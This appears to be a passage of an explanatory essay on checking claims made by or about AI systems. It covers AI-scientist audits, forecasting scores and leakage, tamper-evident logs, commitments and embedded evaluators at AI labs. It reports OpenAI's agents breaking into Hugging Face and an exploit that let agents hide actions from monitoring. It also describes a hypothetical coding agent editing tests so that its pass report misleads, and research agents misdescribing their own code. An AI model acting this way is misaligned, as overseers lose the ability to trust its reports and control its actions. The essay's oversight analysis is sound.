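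The fifth system, ScientistOne, passed all 12 of its score checks and invented none of its 337 references, and 14 of its 15 papers matched their code. But Google researchers built both the system and the audit around the same standard, so the comparison probably favors it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* has a similar conflict of interest because it audits its own system. It found that 3.6–16.7% of that system's claims were mismatched or unverifiable, depending on the comparison. Three rival systems did worse, mostly because more of their claims were unverifiable.

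Passing such an audit shows that a paper describes its own experiment honestly, but someone still has to test whether the result holds elsewhere. AI systems can't yet be trusted to do this alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a benchmark on which they were still far from reliably replicating outstanding machine-learning papers.

AI agents also have trouble designing convincing tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), two agents tested hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented negative results as findings, even though the tests were too weak to support them. Human experts rejected their papers. AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 budget for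 model use unspent.

### Choosing 50 experiments from 1,000 hypotheses

Suppose a laboratory can afford 50 experiments to test the 1,000 hypotheses from the earlier example, of which 100 are true. If it chooses at random, it should expect to test 5 true hypotheses. If it chooses from the 271 that passed the literature filter, 24% of which are true, it should expect 12. If the experiments are perfectly reliable, the filter more than doubles the expected number of discoveries for the same money.

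The experiments also test the filter. If it were useless and only 10% of its selections were true, the laboratory would have about a 0.3% chance of finding 12 or more true hypotheses among 50. A count near 5 would suggest that the filter selected plausible ideas instead of true ones.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) warns that valid results are rare in difficult discovery problems, so wrongly discarding one can be a serious loss. While the laboratory has the budget for only 50 experiments, it loses nothing when the filter rejects true hypotheses, because it can't test all the accepted ones anyway. With a larger budget, it might want to return to the rejected hypotheses. The laboratory should therefore use the filter to decide which hypotheses to test first and keep the rest.

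Real experiments sometimes give wrong results, so the laboratory also has to decide how much money to spend on replication. The table uses the earlier test, which is positive for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones.

| Plan | Expected true discoveries | Expected false discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Test 50 chosen at random | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Test 50 from the filtered list | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Test 40 from the filtered list and repeat every positive result | 6.0 | 0.1 |

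The last plan takes about 49 experiments on average. It removes nearly all the false discoveries but loses about three true ones. That loss is worth accepting if the next step is giving a drug to patients, but not if it is another cheap experiment. These figures depend on the repeated tests being independent.

### Claims that experiments can't reach in time

Robots can speed up some experiments. The A-Lab carried out 353 in 17 days, partly because it heated each sample for only four hours. But Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, notes that laboratories and clinical trials can't easily expand as fast as AI systems generate ideas. Some tests can't go much faster however much money is spent. If an AI system claims that a chemical given to children causes dementia at 70, a direct trial would take more than 60 years.

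Researchers can look for earlier signs of an effect, but they have to show that those signs are relevant to the claim. For example, a quick trial of the heart drugs discussed above that measured only heart rhythm could have missed the increase in deaths.

Other tests would be quick but unethical, such as releasing a modified virus to find out whether it spreads between people, or giving volunteers a dose that is fatal according to an AI system. Researchers can instead study cells, animals or people already exposed by accident, but each substitute adds an assumption. For example, an experiment might show that a dose kills mice, but someone would still have to argue that people respond the same way.

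## Predictions: scoring and consistency

No published source can confirm a prediction when someone makes it, because only future events can show whether it is right. A document that gives the same number is just another forecast.

Search can still supply much of what a forecaster needs. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking an AI system from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It searched the web for five minutes and answered 7%. Some of its reasons were base rates (how often similar things have happened before), such as the failure of fifty years of work on a cold vaccine. Others concerned current conditions, such as a new project's own estimate that it was at least five to seven years from selling a product. These facts are published, but no source confirms the 7%,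 and someone else could read the same pages and say 2%.

A search can also find other people's forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade bets that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents means traders give the event roughly a 40% chance.

AI systems can gather all this faster than people can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

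### Scoring a forecast

If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. A checker therefore scores many forecasts instead of marking each one right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

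A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can't expect a better score from reporting 60% or 90% than from reporting 70%.

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
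| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest report has the best expected score. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q.

Some other common measures don't reward honesty in this way. Accuracy counts how often a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it treats 51% and 99% as the same. Calibration measures whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and it can penalise useful forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the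 eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is more informative but worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. The Brier score correctly rates the second forecast as better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. A forecaster who knows only how often each kind of event happens will average 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. A low average may therefore mean the questions were easy.

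Even a proper score can encourage dishonesty if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election that could go either way. An honest forecaster says 50% to everything and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one result as certain is equally likely to score a perfect 0 or a 1. The gambler's expected score is twice as bad, but a perfect score would probably win the contest. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted structuring answers "to maximize my probability of winning". Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell skill from luck, and questions that depend on the same event hardly count as separate.

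### AI forecasters in late 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its market questions come from prediction platforms, and its dataset questions from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In an earlier update, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081.

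The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Being statistically indistinguishable doesn't establish equal accuracy, because a noisy comparison can miss a real difference. The test gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute says its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

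Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Copying those prices would be a good strategy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. A checker who already knows the market price therefore learns little from an AI forecast that matches it.

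The Metaculus Cup is a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with questions whose answers become known within about four months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

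Metaculus also tests AI systems against professionals it selects. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions and still beat the best bots, though the gap had nearly closed. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems now forecast events a few months away about as well as very good human forecasters, but the evidence that they forecast better is still weak.

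### How later information leaks into tests

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so developers often test forecasters on past events and try to hide what happened next. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways later information still reaches the forecasters.

Testing a forecaster only on questions whose answers are already known can give those answers away. A test in 2025, for example, might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by the time of the test. A forecaster that knows the test's date can therefore infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in a similar way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for this kind of reason.

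Questions that researchers write afterwards from news stories have a different fault. They can hint at their answers, because news stories mostly cover things that happened. One such question asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

Date limits on search engines leak too. A search restricted to January–September 2024 returned a page supposedly published on 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even a correctly dated page can leak information if the search engine ranks it using later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020, the results included an article on how the Electoral College works, a topic that only became relevant to that date in 2021. The date-limited searches described earlier for scientific papers could have leaked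 in the same way, which would make retrieval look more useful for new results than it is.

Finally, the model may remember the outcome from training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines models that read central-bank statements to predict inflation. Given a statement from 2021, a model trained on later commentary can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring it from the text. Developers' published cutoff dates for training data are only approximate. GPT-4o responded that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It could have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting.

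Small leaks matter because the differences between forecasters are small. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on past questions in which AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median score was 0.111. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Nobody knows whether leaks account for the lead, but if they had affected the same share of questions and improved the score on each from 0.2 to 0, they would have lowered the average by 0.0033, which is more than the whole lead.

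Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a model only on events after its release, preferably with questions that are still open. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids waiting for real events by using Freeciv, a strategy game. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game and predict what will happen before the program plays on, so no later information exists to leak. Researchers can also replay the same game with one thing changed to see what difference it makes. However, skill at forecasting Freeciv may not carry over to real events such as elections.

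### Consistency checks

A checker can sometimes find a mistake in a set of forecasts before any of the events happen. Suppose a model says event A has a 60% chance, B has a 50% chance if A happens, and both have a 40% chance of happening together. The first two numbers imply that the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. At least one of the three must be wrong, although the checker can't tell which.

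Betting shows why this is a real mistake. If the model accepted bets at its own odds, a trader could do the following:

- sell it a $1 bet that A and B both happen, for 40 cents
- buy a $1 bet on B for 50 cents, with a refund if A doesn't happen
- buy a 50-cent bet on A for 30 cents.

The trader is 40 cents down after these trades. If both events happen, the trader pays out $1 on the first bet and collects $1.50 on the other two, for a net 50 cents. If only A happens, the last bet pays 50 cents. If A doesn't happen, the trader gets the 50-cent refund. The trader therefore makes a 10-cent profit in every case.

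In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed consistency checks for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. They adapted the idea from software testing, where programmers who don't know the correct output check whether a program's outputs are consistent with each other. One of their test cases was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. It usually evaluated equivalent positions the same way, but in rare cases, rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

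Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts and scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the score was above 0.2. For an event and its opposite, such a score means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
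| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chances of A, B, A given B, and B given A fit together (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks but still failed the last one more than half the time. When the researchers prompted it to consider each question alongside its opposite, its failures on the first check fell to 2.9%, but its failures on rewording rose to 17.3%. The prompt seems to have improved its results on one check without making its forecasts more consistent overall.

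Consistency is useful to a checker mainly if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on a range of models, using ten checks and questions with known outcomes. One of their measures of inconsistency is based on the profit a trader could guarantee, as in the example above. By that measure, models that did worse on the check involving A, B and both also tended to forecast worse. Their failures on the check had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.92 on questions from prediction platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news stories.

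Other checks tracked accuracy much less closely. The correlation for the check on an event and its opposite was 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. All ten checks combined gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Better models tend to do well at everything, which explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy. The 0.92 correlation is also the highest of many results on a small group of models, so it probably overstates how well that check would work on new models.

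Making a model consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. The same researchers built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they weren't reliably more accurate. A model could also pass several checks by answering 50% to every question, though it would fail the check on A and B because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Checkers should therefore use several kinds of check and keep some out of training.

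Perfectly consistent predictions can still be badly wrong. Someone convinced that a war will start next year can give probabilities for oil prices, elections and troop movements that all fit together, and still be wrong about all of them if the war never starts. Passing a consistency check is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, although failing one is good evidence of a mistake.

### Forecasts decades ahead

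Forecasts can be checked for consistency however far off the events are. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have already published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028. Scoring a forecast requires waiting for the outcome. FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040, and nobody can score that forecast until then unless the rate halves sooner. Even then, it will provide only a single result.

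A good record on forecasts made months ahead may be little evidence of accuracy about 2050. Current conditions are a strong guide to next month, but technologies and governments that don't exist yet may shape the middle of the century. Even the best forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from ones that wouldn't about as well as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead.

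Old predictions are of limited help. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that past long-range forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and that there is usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a single study of 25-year forecasts, which covered only human forecasters.

Reciprocal scoring aims to reward careful forecasting without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two panels and paying each person for getting close to the other panel's median forecast. Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If you expect the other panel to research it carefully, your best strategy is to do the same and report what you find.

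The researchers tested this on questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, with outcomes less than a month away. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win a bonus for accuracy, the second could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The median errors of the first two groups were nearly identical (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better), and both were lower than the third group's (−0.34). On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

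This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring when the answer is a few weeks away. It doesn't show that the panels would be right about the next century, because the method rewards agreement, and people can agree on a mistake. If forecasters expect each other to copy the first number from a quick web search, they can win the prize by copying it too. Someone with information that the other panel lacks does better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, anonymous membership and people known to take the work seriously. These measures should reduce laziness and collusion, but they can't remove a bias that both panels share. Two panels made up of copies of the same AI model, for example, would probably agree whether or not they were right.

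Good forecasters may share such a bias about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, by the end of the year. Good forecasters should see some of their 5% events happen, but these misses may all come from one underlying error. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who expected faster progress than both panels would have lost money by saying so.

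## Private facts: access in place of publication

For most private facts, such as whether a coding agent ran its tests, the evidence already exists but somebody else controls it, so checking them requires access. Unless a court or a law intervenes, the owner of the evidence decides who gets access and on what terms, and those terms limit what a check can establish.

### Searching a private collection

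The simplest arrangement is to let the checker search the owner's files. Retrieval works on internal messages and training records much as it does on journals, so one query may settle a claim that has no published source. A match shows that a document in the files supports the claim, but the checker still has to trust that the document is accurate and unaltered, and that the owner handed over everything relevant.

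That last assumption caused trouble after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, sent investigators to OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three trips. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had flagged gaps in the data. If they had missed the gaps, they could have taken a failed search as evidence that something hadn't happened.

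### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is better evidence if nobody can rewrite it without being detected. Engineers can ensure this with a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

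In a tamper-evident log, the program hashes each entry together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n).

Suppose a log has 500 entries and an outsider holds a copy of the last hash, h₅₀₀. If someone later changes entry 40, h₄₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. The outsider can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches the copy. A match shows that nobody has altered the 500 entries since the outsider received the hash, but not that the entries were true when the program wrote them or that every action produced an entry.

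A hash chain can't reveal an action that never reached the log, and such missing entries are a practical danger. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

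Somebody also has to read the entries. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's own figures for the monitoring of its agents. One monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

### When an agent reports on its own work

In the earlier example, a coding agent reports, "I ran the test suite and all 212 tests pass." A developer can check this by routing the agent's commands through a separate program that the agent can't edit. The program stores each command, its time and its output, along with hashes of the code and the test files.

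If the log shows no test run, the report is false. The log might instead show a run with 209 passes, then changes to three test files, then a run with 212 passes. The report would then be literally true but possibly misleading, because the agent may have weakened the tests instead of fixing the code. A log that stored only the final output would not show the changes to the test files.

Good figures on how often such reports are false are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from research agents, such as the one in Meng and colleagues' audit whose papers mostly misdescribed their own code. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing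 key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". This is one researcher's impression of a difficult task, so it doesn't give an error rate for reports about tests.

A team can estimate its own agents' rate of false reports by checking a random sample of reports against the logs. If 5% of reports are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false report (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). So if all 60 are true, the rate is probably below about 5%. Sampling takes far less work than checking every report, but it can easily miss a rare, serious falsehood.

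### Auditors who promise confidentiality

A company that won't publish its files can show them to an outside auditor, who keeps the details secret and publishes a conclusion. The public still has to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, and that the company showed the auditor the right evidence.

OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood's monitoring review, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and The Straits Times reports that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The review is good evidence that the vulnerabilities existed, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement that they were fixed.

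### Committing to a claim in advance

Sometimes the owner of a claim wants to keep it secret now and prove later that it hasn't changed. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible with a single hash. For example, a chemist might measure the melting point of her compound on 1 March but not want competitors to see the result until June.

1. She writes "The compound melts at 214 °C" in a file and adds a long random string.
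2. She runs the file through SHA-256 and publishes the hash somewhere with a date that she can't alter, such as a newspaper.
3. In June she publishes the file itself, including the random string.
4. Anyone can now hash the file and compare the result with the one in the newspaper.

If the hashes match, the file existed in exactly this form when the newspaper came out. Without the random string, a competitor could hash the same sentence with 200 °C, 201 °C and so on until one matched, and learn the result in March.

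A commitment proves the content and date of a claim, but not that the claim is true. If the chemist misread 214 °C as 204 °C, her commitment to the wrong figure would pass the same check. The commitment also doesn't prove that she made the measurement, since she could have copied the figure from a colleague.

People can also cheat by making many commitments and revealing only the best one. With ten yes-or-no questions, a forecaster could commit to all 1,024 possible sets of answers and later reveal only the correct one. The checker therefore needs to know how many commitments the forecaster made. First Proof's organisers faced less suspicion of this kind because they published one set of encrypted answers alongside the questions.

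### Proving something about a secret without revealing it

A commitment keeps the text secret only until its owner reveals it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner convince a checker that a statement about the secret is true without ever revealing the secret.

The usual illustration involves two balls that differ only in colour and a colour-blind friend. You want to convince your friend that the colours differ without saying which ball is red. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers your friend has good reason to believe you.

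Systems such as SP1 Hypercube, discussed earlier, can prove that a computer program ran correctly. A company could commit to its code and tests, then prove to a customer that the code passes all 212 tests without revealing the code. The customer would still have to trust that the tests are worth passing and that the company delivers the same code. The proof also wouldn't show whether an agent had run the tests before it reported doing so. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the program, so the method is impractical for something as large as training a leading AI model.

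### Did OpenAI's proof draw on private drafts?

On 7 September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations the next day. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* quotes Buckmaster as saying that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. Buckmaster has written that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

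OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that none of the company's researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that OpenAI thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The question of whether OpenAI "drew on" private work combines several claims, and each needs different evidence.

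| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| A rumour about the pair's work prompted the effort | Dated internal messages | Accepts this, but says it learned only later whose work the rumour concerned |
| A person or agent at OpenAI opened the drafts | Access logs for the pair's accounts | Denies it |
| OpenAI's prompts passed on the pair's ideas | The full prompts, with dates | Denies it and says it offered to show the pair all the prompts |
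| Training used data from the pair's sessions | Account settings and records of training data | Can't rule it out |

The last claim is the hardest to check. Good records could show whether the sessions entered the training data, but not whether they affected the proof. To find that out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and repeat the search. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars" even without retraining.

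Comparing the published proofs takes much less work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", but Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this. Even very different proofs could share a starting idea, such as attacking the version of the problem with an external force. OpenAI says that it assigned separate groups of agents to all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. That assignment would explain the choice of a version with a force without any leak, and dated prompts could confirm that it happened. The Lean check that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes can't show where the ideas came from, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on their source.

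Cryptographic commitments would have made the prompts better evidence. If OpenAI had published a hash of its prompts every day, Buckmaster could now confirm that the ones it showed him were the originals. If he and Alpöge had published hashes of their drafts in August, they could prove what they had written by then, but not that anyone at OpenAI had read it.

A researcher might struggle to force OpenAI to open its records. Im (2026) explains in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* that AI companies write their own terms of service and that their privacy policies may not count as contracts. Trade secret law may not apply either, if entering research into a company's model counts as giving up the secrecy of that research. Regulators could still act against misleading privacy statements.

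If AI companies disclosed how they produced each result, there would be less need for lawsuits. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory panel urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind mathematical results. OpenAI's October release included summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing power and the number of problems attempted. Full prompts would be more useful than these in a dispute like Buckmaster's.

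### Claude's rating of Claude's work

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely on its own). According to Mint, AI "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

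IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own work. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Using a separate model removes some mistakes, but two versions of Claude may both overrate the same kind of work.

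Suppose the rating model misses 10% of the tasks that Claude leads and wrongly counts 10% of the others. A true share of 20% would then be measured as 26%. But the same error rates would have given at least 10% for February, when Anthropic's figure was under 1%. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the model can't have wrongly counted that many of February's tasks. It may have wrongly counted more of August's, because by then more of the work was close to the line between collaborating and leading. The steep rise is therefore more believable than the exact figure of 26% for August.

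An auditor could test the figure by drawing 200 of the 15,000 tasks at random and asking people to rate them from the original records, without seeing Claude's ratings. If the index is roughly a share of tasks, the sample would give an estimate accurate to within about six percentage points. The auditor would also have to look for work missing from the 15,000 tasks. A conversation in a corridor about what to try next leaves no written record, and omitting such human work would make Claude's share look too large.

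Outsiders have criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject before. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of the company's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a third party should survey or interview the staff instead. The new index relies on work records, an improvement on asking people how productive they feel, but Anthropic still controls the records.

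Anthropic says that other labs could reproduce the index with third-party validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That would help, because the public otherwise depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies (CSET, *When AI Builds AI*).

### Embedded evaluators: promises and terms

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it should work.

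Embedded evaluators can examine more than the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final model could not have caught them.

The companies have reasons to limit what evaluators publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that computing and training details are commercially sensitive. Reuters reports that the companies also feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic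 replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Critics reply that the information a company wants to protect may be what readers need to judge a risk. Evaluators also know that a company can refuse to invite them back. METR and Redwood acknowledged that their worries about deterring developers from bringing in evaluators influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

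The reasons for secrecy are good grounds for withholding a model's design or instructions for making a weapon, but much weaker grounds for letting a company approve an evaluator's conclusions. An evaluator can say that a redaction weakens the public evidence for a conclusion without revealing what the company removed.

The agreements since October differ greatly on these points. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and later commentary describe the terms of those agreements.

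| Evaluator and company | Task | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
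| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months assessing whether models work against their developers | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved | Redactions; can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks reviewing alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

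METR's agreement with Anthropic comes fairly close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's agreements fall well short of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

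Being paid by the company it evaluates also threatens an evaluator's independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would also make it harder for a company to punish an unfavourable report by hiring a different evaluator.

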